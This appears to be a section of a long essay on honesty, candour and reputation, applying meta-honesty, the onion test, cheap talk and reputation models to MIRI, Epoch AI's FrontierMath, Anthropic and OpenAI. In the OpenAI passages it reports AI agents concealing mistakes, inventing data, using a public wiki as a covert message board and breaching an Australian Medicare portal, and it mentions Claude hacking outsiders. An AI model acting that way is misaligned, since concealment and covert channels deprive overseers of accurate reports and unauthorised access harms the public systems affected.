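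Refusing to answer avoids lying, but it still reveals information unless the speaker also refuses when she has nothing to hide. Yudkowsky calls this kind of refusal Glomarizing, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used on a secret mission, and officials do it when they say they "can neither confirm nor deny" a report. Suppose a woman shelters a fugitive on one evening in a hundred and always declines to discuss those evenings. If she also declines to discuss one in ten of her ordinary evenings, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises the probability that she was sheltering someone from 1% to about 9%. To reveal nothing, she would have to refuse every time she was asked about her evening. Even then, police who didn't know about her policy would probably search the house.

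Glomarizing, or refusing to confirm or deny something, works on narrow subjects. A navy can refuse to say which of its submarines carry nuclear weapons, because it can give the same answer about all of them and people understand why. Yudkowsky wants people to treat questions about meta-honesty in a similar way, since a hypothetical question can be a disguised way of asking what someone has done. If asked whether he would lie about robbing a bank, he would describe the sort of person he is and say little about banks. Such conversations quickly become complicated, and he worries that meta-honesty may be too subtle for ordinary people to use.

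### Misleading with true sentences

Yudkowsky had strengthened the rule against lying where it was weakest, but people can deceive each other very well without lying. Zack M. Davis, in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), points out that "literally true" can mean true as the audience will understand the statement, or true under some interpretation that the speaker could defend later, which is an easy test to pass.

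Davis borrows an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. He imagines the scientist who drafts the institute's statement. The alloy has done better than steel in every test, but the scientist's boss expects bad news, so the scientist writes that a crack may possibly appear after heavy use. He judges this literally true, since almost anything may possibly happen. Every sentence in the statement passes the same test, yet the public concludes that the metal is dangerous. Davis fears that when people are under pressure to deceive, a rule against lying trains them to mislead by other means and to feel honest while they do it.

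He grants that the rule has some value, because an enemy limited to true facts is less dangerous than one who can lie, and he admits that he has no better theory. But the objection shows that literal truth is not a complete standard. This matters a good deal for companies, because their lawyers are likely to catch a plain falsehood before publication.

Meta-honesty does somewhat better. In the short version of his rule, Yudkowsky asks people to be honest about when they would "lie or mislead", so a listener could ask an organisation's director when he would leave out unwelcome results. A director who knew he did this would have to admit it. But Davis's scientist would sincerely reply that he never misleads anyone.

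### Who has to ask

Viktoriya Malyasova raised other objections after applying for a job at MIRI and never getting the reply she expected. In *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* (2022), she wrote that she was "creeped out" to find that people there had developed norms for deceiving others. She alleged that she had seen someone invoke meta-honesty to lie for public relations, though she was somewhat reassured when Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said he had decided to be more honest. Some commenters saw no connection between meta-honesty and her application. One of them called explicit reasoning about when to be dishonest worthwhile, but granted that it can unsettle people and sometimes lead them to act badly.

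Malyasova's allegation about public relations rests on her word, but her four arguments can be judged without it. Two of them concern the difficulty of asking people when they would lie. In most workplaces it is offensive to question someone's integrity without solid proof, yet under meta-honesty a person who feels misled is partly to blame if she never asked. Asking is also riskier for the weaker party. A job applicant, for example, could hurt her chances by asking a recruiter when he would lie to applicants. Malyasova noticed that the powerful person asks the questions in Yudkowsky's invented dialogues, where a Gestapo officer questions a householder and a headmaster questions a pupil. She guessed that employees never question their bosses in this way, and she had never seen anyone on LessWrong do it.

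Third, she argues that the practice does not scale. A newcomer cannot learn the rules of a hundred strangers the way friends can learn one another's, and an organisation's staff could not answer hundreds of emails about honesty after every announcement.

All three arguments succeed against a practice that depends on private questions, but they are much weaker if an organisation's leaders publish their rules before anyone asks. A research nonprofit could state on its website that it keeps some funders confidential, or that staff may not discuss unpublished results. Everyone could then learn this from one page, without having to offend a recruiter by asking. The onion test already requires this kind of notice, which is a reason to prefer it for organisations. But Messinger and Critch say that nobody needs to give warning of what people already expect, so a bad habit can pass the test once it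 is common enough to be expected.

Malyasova's last argument is that meta-honesty can't restore trust after a lie, because once you catch someone lying, you should doubt everything he has told you, including his claim to be meta-honest. This is right about most lies. An ordinary liar would also claim to be truthful about when he lies, so the claim is almost no evidence that he is (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But the argument is wrong about a lie that fits an exception the speaker had already announced. If a friend told you last year that she would lie to protect a fugitive, and you now learn that she has, she behaved as she said she would. The argument also counts equally against the wizard's code, since a liar can claim to keep that too. Under either standard, people rebuild trust through a record of statements that others have been able to check.

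Ben Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, defends the idea, but his reservation about it may be more damaging than Malyasova's objections. He thinks meta-honesty is a demanding form of honesty, and that people can't cooperate well unless they discuss the hard cases truthfully. But on first reading he thought Yudkowsky was permitting any lie that one is open about, and he and his friends needed several readings to understand the essay. He expected that people who picked up the word without the details would accuse each other of breaking rules that they had understood differently. He suggests letting anyone in such a conversation ask to drop the word "meta-honesty" and describe the actual situation.

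Pace writes that when he starts to say he will do something later, he sometimes stops, admits there is perhaps a 30% chance he will remember, and sets a reminder on his phone. Similarly, when someone asked an Anthropic employee in 2023 whether the company would really pause, the employee could have given the odds that the policy would still be in force in three years.

### MIRI's announced secrecy

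AI safety organisations have reasons to keep secrets, some of them good. Publishing how to get round a model's safeguards could help criminals, and staff owe confidentiality to applicants and to one another. The standards differ on how an organisation should keep secrets.

In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. Soares acknowledged that, until then, people had naturally assumed that a research nonprofit does good by publishing.

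One reason he gave was that MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about basic concepts such as optimisation, and he thought their half-formed ideas would be of little use to others. He compared those ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later reduced to three lines of mathematics. Another was that writing for outsiders took time that MIRI did not think it could spare.

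MIRI's most important reason for keeping research private was that an insight about safety might also help someone build more powerful AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, makes calculations safer without making them faster, so publishing an idea of that sort does no harm. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop systems that can. Soares could not tell in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find. Researchers who worried about this had begun to avoid whole lines of thought, and they reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private.

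He also listed the policy's drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, and would get less outside criticism. Donors would find it harder to know whether the work was worth supporting. Four days later, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) mentioned the policy and opened the annual fundraiser. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) mentioned the policy again.

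This passes the onion test comfortably. A donor who gave money in December 2018 knew what kind of work MIRI was hiding, and a new researcher who saw the unpublished work would have had no reason to be shocked that it existed. Soares also came fairly close to deep honesty. He wrote that he was describing his own thinking, not trying to persuade every rational person to adopt the same strategy, and he volunteered a fact that could have reduced donations to MIRI. A footnote explains that other staff wrote some of the words under his name.

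An honest announcement of secrecy is no evidence that the secrets are valuable. An organisation with such a policy would publish little whether it had made dangerous discoveries or discovered nothing. The results that MIRI did release would not be a fair sample of its work either, since staff chose them for their expected benefit. Donors had to rely on the researchers' judgement or on MIRI's earlier papers. Job applicants had less evidence, and Malyasova suggested that they might judge MIRI by whether its website was up to date.

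### What Epoch AI told its mathematicians

Epoch AI concealed much less than MIRI did but misled people more. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of new, extremely hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and Epoch kept them secret so that no company could train a model on the answers. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when earlier models had solved no more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support", which the four previous versions had not acknowledged.

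In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the project complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about its connection to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Epoch had told contributors to take strict precautions, such as not discussing the problems by email, and had asked them to sign confidentiality agreements. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* adds that these agreements covered only the problems and that there were more than 60 mathematicians. According to the contractor, most people believed that the questions and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor's example of this belief was an outsider's comment on another website, so it is not a record of what Epoch told anyone.

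Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing who was paying or that OpenAI had access to much of the data. Staff had told some mathematicians, but not systematically, that an AI company was providing money, and had not named it. He wrote that Epoch should have made openness with contributors "a non-negotiable part" of the agreement.

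Epoch AI gave a fuller account later that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a reserved set of 50. Epoch could not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Before the November launch, Epoch had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role, but it received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Epoch also admitted that the agreement had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, which weakens the contract as an excuse.

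Epoch did little wrong by the standard of literal truth, because a paper that omits its sponsor contains no false statement about it. Meta-honesty would have helped only a mathematician who thought to ask whether Epoch would hide a funder's name if the funder insisted. But Epoch failed the onion test, because people who know that a nonprofit is keeping their problems secret from AI companies do not expect one of those companies to own them. Epoch could have passed the test with a sentence that the contract seems to have allowed: "An AI company is paying for this, and we can't tell you which one or what it will receive." Some people would have declined to contribute, and others might have asked for more money, since some mathematicians would charge a charity less than they would charge OpenAI.

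One LessWrong commenter suspected that this was why Epoch had kept quiet, but the contractor who made the original complaint suggested that the staff who recruited mathematicians might not have been the ones who dealt with OpenAI. The uneven disclosure supports the contractor's view, because people planning to hide the sponsorship would not have told some of the mathematicians about it. That does not excuse Epoch's leaders for agreeing to keep their funder's name secret at OpenAI's request, which they could have refused. Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid someone to criticise an organisation and can themselves be secret, can create the same problem.

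### The reserved problems

Epoch's first replies added some confusion. Besiroglu wrote as if Epoch already had a reserved set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing it. According to Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal, Glazer also promised that OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to these problems and that the test would be "airtight". Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 problems without their solutions.

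The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* (2025), called this a sham. He argued that OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, just as Epoch could, and that no other company would see them in advance. His argument shows that the reserved set is not "airtight", but the set is still useful. OpenAI would have had to cheat on purpose to exploit it, whereas a company that holds the solutions can let them into its training data by accident. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently. Epoch has since published its own results for OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discusses why they differ from the company's. But Epoch's runs covered 290 problems, including some whose solutions OpenAI had.

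Besiroglu had also said that OpenAI had promised, in a "verbal agreement", not to train on the problems. Several commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributor replied that a written promise would not reassure him much, because he saw no way to check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others feared that OpenAI could test many small models on the problems and keep whatever improved the score, without ever training on them. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. The contractor then conceded that, if this was true, it had been wrong to pass on a rumour to the contrary, but this did not change the complaint about what Epoch had told contributors.

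Epoch promised in January 2025 to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and its public pages have changed since then. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* states near the top that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It also reports Epoch's unwelcome finding that 42% of the problems in its best-known product contained errors, and that Epoch published corrections in June 2026. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement. Epoch AI's *Support Us* lists three projects for OpenAI, along with work for Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, and commits Epoch to disclosing any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. The list may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, so someone asked to contribute to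 a small project would have to look elsewhere for the disclosure or ask for it.

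## When a candid public statement is evidence of honesty

When Epoch AI's staff reported errors in 42% of the problems in their best-known benchmark, they gave outsiders some reason to believe their other statements too. People who cared only about the benchmark's reputation would probably have fixed the errors quietly. The report was a candid statement, one in which a speaker volunteers what she believes, including what is unwelcome or damaging to say. Such a statement is evidence of her honesty only to the extent that a dishonest speaker would have been less likely to make it.

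### A warning and an admission

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The probability of this statement might be 0.6 if the company's leaders are honest and 0.4 if they are self-serving, because it makes their product sound powerful and makes them sound responsible. Now suppose she announces instead that one of the company's models got past its safeguards and that staff took two months to notice. Even honest leaders might keep quiet about that for fear of losing customers, but self-serving leaders would hardly ever admit it.

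| Statement | Probability if honest | Probability if self-serving | Likelihood ratio | Belief in honesty, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Damaging admission | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| The same admission, if it also impresses investors | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 | 67% |

The figures are invented, but the difficulty in the last row is real. A model that gets past its safeguards shows that it is capable, so a company that admits its model is dangerous can also be advertising it. OpenAI once published a frank report on an internal model that had misbehaved badly enough for staff to take it offline. According to *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, the company kept the report off its official account because it worried that people would see it as self-promotional hype.

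Silence is weak evidence in this example. Honest leaders don't make the damaging admission 70% of the time and self-serving ones don't 95% of the time, so silence lowers the probability that a leader is honest only from 50% to about 42%.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it is no harder or riskier for the speaker if it is false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but that it gets vaguer as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge.

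In a simple version of their model, a company's leaders know how dangerous their AI is, on a scale from 0 to 1. A legislator thinks every level is equally likely and wants rules as strict as the danger warrants. The leaders want rules 0.1 less strict. If the legislator believed whatever figure they reported, leaders whose AI was at 0.5 would report 0.4, so she can't take exact figures at face value.

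The legislator can believe a cruder message. Suppose leaders say "dangerous" when the level is above 0.7 and "fairly safe" when it is below, and she sets the rules at the average of the range, 0.85 or 0.35. Leaders whose model is at 0.7 want rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Those with a more dangerous model prefer 0.85 and those with a safer one prefer 0.35, so nobody gains by lying. But if leaders wanted rules set 0.25 or more below the danger level, no dividing line would remove the incentive to lie, and she would learn nothing from them. Real legislators have a harder task, since they may not know whether a company's leaders are understating the danger because they fear regulation or exaggerating it to get rules that burden their rivals.

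A costly signal is an act that is easier for an honest actor than for a dishonest one. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the example of education. If able workers find a degree easier to get, employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if its holders learned nothing useful. A car maker's five-year warranty is also a costly signal, because it costs far more to honour if the cars are unreliable. A full-page advertisement about safety is expensive, but it is not a costly signal because a careless company pays as much for it as a careful one.

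Amodei has defended Anthropic by listing what it gave up. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's October reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed nine ways in which the company seemed to be racing ahead or weakening oversight. Amodei's list includes Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California AI safety law, its strict filters against biological weapons, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal through such acts, though he thinks other considerations forced it to act in several cases.

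The filters are probably the strongest evidence of the three, because they are likely to frustrate some legitimate customers and a company that did not care about weapons would gain by loosening them. Support for a law is weaker evidence if the company already does what the law requires, because the law mostly burdens its competitors.

### Plain speaking and tact

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had met many people who privately wanted progress towards very capable AI to stop but publicly asked for less. These people thought a halt was unachievable and feared that nobody would take them seriously on smaller matters if they called for one. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads others is lying, whatever the motive.

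They also thought it was bad strategy. Politicians judge what is reasonable partly by what experts ask for, so an expert who asks for less than he wants makes the full demand look more extreme and makes it harder for the next person to voice. Experts who hide their views also can't find out how many of them agree. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares added that listeners are more likely to find the subject of extinction embarrassing if the speaker seems embarrassed by it.

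This argument is strong against advocates who let a legislator think a modest bill would satisfy them, but weaker against ordinary tact. An adviser with twenty minutes to explain a bill on testing may reasonably spend them on testing. People who disagree about extinction can support the same bill, and she may lose some of them if she insists on settling that question first. She may also be less certain than a blunt sentence would make her sound.

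But if the legislator asks whether the bill would be enough, and she thinks it wouldn't, she has to say so. To pass the onion test, she should also mention, unprompted, that she has larger worries the bill does not address. Karnofsky did something similar in *We're Not Ready*, published the same month as Leahy and Alfour's essay. He wrote that the world would pause if it were up to him, and then argued for more limited measures, so readers could see both what he wanted and what he was asking for. Tact is seldom a good reason to omit such a disclosure, since it takes only a sentence or two.

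A blunt statement is also stronger evidence of honesty when the audience may not welcome it. An adviser who tells a Senate hearing that AI may kill everyone might not be invited back, but she risks little by saying the same thing to donors who are already worried.

### MIRI's public pessimism

MIRI's leaders were blunter than most. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI and should at least try to fail with more dignity. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether the post is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then hints that it isn't. The post upset some readers and left others unsure how to take it. The ambiguity also made it weaker evidence of candour, because Yudkowsky could later disown the post as a joke.

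MIRI later stopped being ambiguous. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because MIRI's leaders thought research on controlling AI was very unlikely to succeed in time. That May, MIRI announced that it would be blunt and try to persuade the major powers to shut down the most advanced AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025.

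Nobody seems to have measured what this did to trust in MIRI, so the only evidence is individual reactions. Soares's resolve to be more honest partly reassured Malyasova. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed the book although he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill shares much of its authors' concern but found their arguments disappointing. Despite these disagreements, neither Shanahan nor MacAskill treated the book as insincere.

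Bluntness therefore seems to have helped people believe that MIRI's leaders mean what they say. It did less to make people trust their judgement, and may have reduced that trust among readers who found the book's title overconfident. Bourgon's statement about research was probably the strongest evidence of honesty, because donors to a research nonprofit could have taken it as a reason to stop giving. MIRI risks less by making further pessimistic statements now that its supporters expect them, and a frightening title can help to sell a book.

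### Warnings from companies that are raising money

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said in essays, in social media posts and at the United Nations that the most advanced American models were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent testing. Both companies were then expected to go public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports that experts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military uses of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its recent pause in training.

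Anthropic's reply is somewhat persuasive, because a share sale in 2026 cannot explain a warning from 2023. In May of that year, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, argues that no other AI company has had its warnings turned against it so brutally, and notes that by June the White House had shut down Anthropic's flagship models. But such harm is evidence of a speaker's motives only if the speaker expected it when giving the warning.

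Many outsiders care less about the timing than about why these companies keep building what they warn about. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that someone who takes the warnings seriously will naturally ask whether the builders are "some kind of death cult". One explanation is that the leaders don't believe what they say. Another is that they do, and think less careful people would build the technology if they stopped. A general warning is likely under either explanation, so it is weak evidence for which one is true.

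Testimony from former staff is more useful evidence. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left Anthropic partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for its existence. He was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind. Yet he is confident that Amodei is "driven by an immense care for the world". A critic who only wanted to damage Anthropic would probably have left that out, so his statement is better evidence of Amodei's sincerity than praise from a current employee. Zarkesh worries that sincere people can talk themselves into almost any compromise that keeps them ahead.

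More specific admissions vary in how much they could harm the organisation that makes them. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) points to Amodei's acknowledgement that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. This is more useful than a general warning, but it applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, so a customer who believed it would have no reason to switch.

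Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing its safety methods, said something more damaging that month. On 8 September an engineer, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Ali (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* suggested that this might complicate the share sale. Hubinger's statement is much closer to the damaging admission in the table than to the general warning. But it is evidence of his own honesty, and only indirectly of the honesty of the executives he works for.

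### When someone asks directly

Soares (2026) made a more pointed complaint on 19 November in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short of this and calls the company's communications "slimy".

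Soares's example is a television interview from September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned instead to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon had not been expressing concern primarily about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed this almost immediately. Soares writes that the closest Amodei came to an answer was to say that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

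A speaker with a prepared text can excuse an omission by saying he had to choose what to mention. Amodei did not have that excuse, because Cooper had asked him directly. "Things go wrong" could mean anything from a recession to extinction. By the standard of deep honesty, Amodei should have said yes or no, or explained why he would rather not answer.

However, Amodei had given his opinion elsewhere. He signed the 2023 statement, and in September 2025 he said he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". People also answer badly on television without meaning to deceive, and a critic will naturally choose the worst clip. Amodei was publishing essays on the same danger that month, so although lawyers often tell executives to say little before a share sale, that is a poor explanation here.

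His reply to Calvin came a month before Soares's post, so it does not answer the charge. He did concede in the reply that Anthropic could have handled some of its communications better, including a letter to Congress in which the company blamed a misconfiguration for incidents where its model Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later walked back the letter.

One evasive answer should lower a viewer's opinion of a leader's honesty only a little. If leaders who adjust the truth to their audience are twice as likely to dodge such a question as leaders who don't, a viewer who thought there was a 20% chance that Amodei adjusts the truth in this way should now think it about 33%. Repeated evasion would be more serious, especially if he were frank with specialists and vague with the general public.

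### OpenAI's reports on its own agents

Some of OpenAI's admissions are harder to explain as advertising. On 16 September 2026 it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which set out how it would track, investigate and disclose unintended behaviour by its models, along with six reports of such behaviour. In one case a model in training had left notes telling later runs to conceal mistakes, and in another a model had invented data to answer a routine question. A month later the total was 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of the latest four incidents as critical.

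Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that journalists and safety researchers had reported some incidents before OpenAI did. OpenAI promised the framework only after one such case, in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. It called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". A confession is weak evidence of honesty when exposure is likely, because a dishonest company would confess too. The reports about events inside OpenAI's training runs are better evidence, since outsiders would probably never have found out about them.

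The framework is also voluntary, and outsiders do not know how many incidents OpenAI has found, so they cannot tell whether 19 is nearly all of them or a small fraction. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described how voluntary disclosure can work when buyers know that every seller can prove the quality of his goods at no cost. The seller with the best goods proves it, and buyers then assume that the silent ones are worse than average. This gives the next best seller a reason to speak up, and so on until only the worst is silent. The process depends on buyers knowing that each seller has something to reveal, whereas outsiders do not know whether OpenAI has more incidents to report.

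What happened in Australia makes the company look slower to speak. In June an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
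| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review of "billions" of runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the delay angered the prime minister.

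For up to 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, which reflects badly on its monitoring but not on its honesty. The company says it has since extended that monitoring and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of them checking the facts, but it could have sent a preliminary warning in an hour, and until it sent one, someone else could have used the same weakness.

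The email was fairly candid. In it, OpenAI said that one of its models had got into the system and that there was no evidence the model had seen patients' records, and it offered a briefing. But OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to a general inbox, as a helpful stranger might. It should have telephoned someone senior, because its own agent had broken into a government system.

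None of the six reports that OpenAI published on 16 September concerned the portal. That omission is easier to defend than OpenAI's delay in telling the agency. The agency had confirmed the weakness only the day before, government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and the public could wait until the portal was safe. But the agency needed to know at once, and publishing the six reports did not make up for telling it late.

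### Admitting a broken promise

A candid statement can be evidence both that the speaker tells the truth and that she doesn't reliably keep her commitments. Suppose a photographer has agreed to cover a wedding in June, and emails the couple in March to say that she has taken a better-paid job on that date. She could have waited and pretended to be ill on the morning of the wedding. The couple now have more reason to believe what she tells them, but less reason to rely on her next promise, because she broke this one for a better offer.

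Anthropic's announcement that it was dropping its commitment to pause is also evidence of honesty, since less honest leaders could have kept the wording and found a way around it later. If people condemn an announced breach as harshly as a hidden one, they give companies a reason to hide the next. But if announcing a breach fully excused it, a company could get out of any promise by announcing that it no longer applied, and its promises would be no more binding than statements of intention.

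## How a reputation is built, spent and lost

A reputation is what people expect of someone because of their past conduct. A photographer who drops a wedding for a better-paid job risks losing future work as well as the couple's goodwill, because some of the guests will marry too and will ask the couple about their photographer. Economists have worked out when the fear of losing a good reputation will make a selfish person keep their word.

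### Why later partners matter

The best-known model of reputation began as a puzzle about price wars. A chain store has branches in twenty towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. If the rival opens, the chain can share the market or cut prices until both lose money. Sharing is better for the chain in that town, but fighting the first rival might seem worthwhile if it scares off the other nineteen. The economist Reinhard Selten showed that this reasoning fails. In the twentieth town, the chain will share because no rivals remain to scare off. Everyone can foresee this, so fighting in the nineteenth town would achieve nothing either, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

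Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, solved the puzzle by assuming that rivals see a small chance that the chain's owner prefers fighting them to sharing a market. An ordinary owner then has a reason to fight too, because the first time he shares a market, all the remaining rivals will know that he doesn't have this preference.

In one version of their example, a rival gains 0.5 if the owner shares the market and loses 0.5 if he fights, and rivals initially see a 10% chance that he is aggressive. They stay out of the first seventeen towns. In the eighteenth, entering becomes worthwhile because so few towns remain that an ordinary owner would fight only a third of the time. If the owner does fight, rivals raise their estimate that he is aggressive to 25%. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar conclusion in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*,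 published in the same issue of the journal.

The argument also applies to promises. An opportunist, who breaks his word whenever he gains by it, will imitate an honest person while enough future partners are watching. This benefits the early partners but makes his record hard to interpret. After seventeen quiet towns, rivals still think there is a 10% chance that the owner is aggressive, because both kinds of owner would have had the same history. Similarly, a long record of kept promises may show only that the person has not yet had enough to gain by breaking one.

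### Cashing in

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point it may be in his interest to "cash in" on his reputation. An unreliable adviser therefore tells the truth while little depends on it and deceives when the stakes are high. For example, a financial adviser who means to cheat a widow would invest her first £500 and her next £2,000 sensibly, then cheat her when she had the money from selling her house.

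Put simply, an opportunist keeps a promise when

gain from breaking it < probability that people find out × value of their future trust

A kept promise is good evidence of reliability only if an opportunist might well have broken it. Suppose an observer thinks an organisation's leaders are equally likely to be reliable or opportunistic, and that reliable leaders always keep their promises.

| Evidence | Probability if they are opportunists | Likelihood ratio | Belief that they are reliable, starting from 50% |
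| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cheap promise kept | 0.95 | 1.05 | 51% |
| Ten cheap promises kept | 0.60 | 1.67 | 63% |
| One costly promise kept | 0.20 | 5 | 83% |

The 0.60 is 0.95 to the power of ten. An observer would need to see more than thirty easy promises kept to learn as much as from the hard one. Even 63% is probably too high, because the calculation treats each promise as a separate test. Opportunists who have decided to behave well until a large opportunity appears will keep all ten for the same reason, so the last nine add almost no evidence to the first.

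Publishing a promised report on time is usually easy for an AI company. A list of twenty kept commitments may contain only promises of that kind, and none as hard to keep as holding back a finished model while competitors sell theirs.

People often protect themselves by starting small. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a related problem, in which an adviser does not know whether the person he advises shares his interests. If their interests may differ a lot, the best arrangement for both starts with minor decisions and then raises the stakes. In one case, each decision matters four times as much as the one before, so the last of three accounts for about 76% of their total importance. The paper also mentions laboratory experiments in which people who could set the stakes themselves started small.

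A donor can follow this advice by giving a research nonprofit £50,000 before she gives it £5 million. This protects her less well in the final round, because most of the money is at stake then and a nonprofit whose interests differ from hers has no further reason to protect its reputation.

The public has the same problem with AI companies on a larger scale. The companies' leaders made their first safety promises about models that could do fairly little harm, but those promises will matter most for the models that can do the most harm. If a company's leaders came to believe their next system would put them permanently ahead, they might see it as the final round. Outsiders' future trust would then be worth little to them, and years of good conduct would be poor evidence of what they would do. I know of no evidence that any company's leaders think this way, but they could do so for a long time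 before anyone outside noticed.

### When outsiders see little

In Kreps and Wilson's model, rivals see everything the chain does, but a restaurant's customers don't see the kitchen. If the cook buys cheaper fish one evening, a disappointed diner can't tell whether the restaurant is cutting corners or had bad luck. If bad meals are twice as common when it cuts corners, a new customer who was 50% sure that the restaurant was good will lower her belief to 33%, while a regular who was 99% sure will lower his only to 98%.

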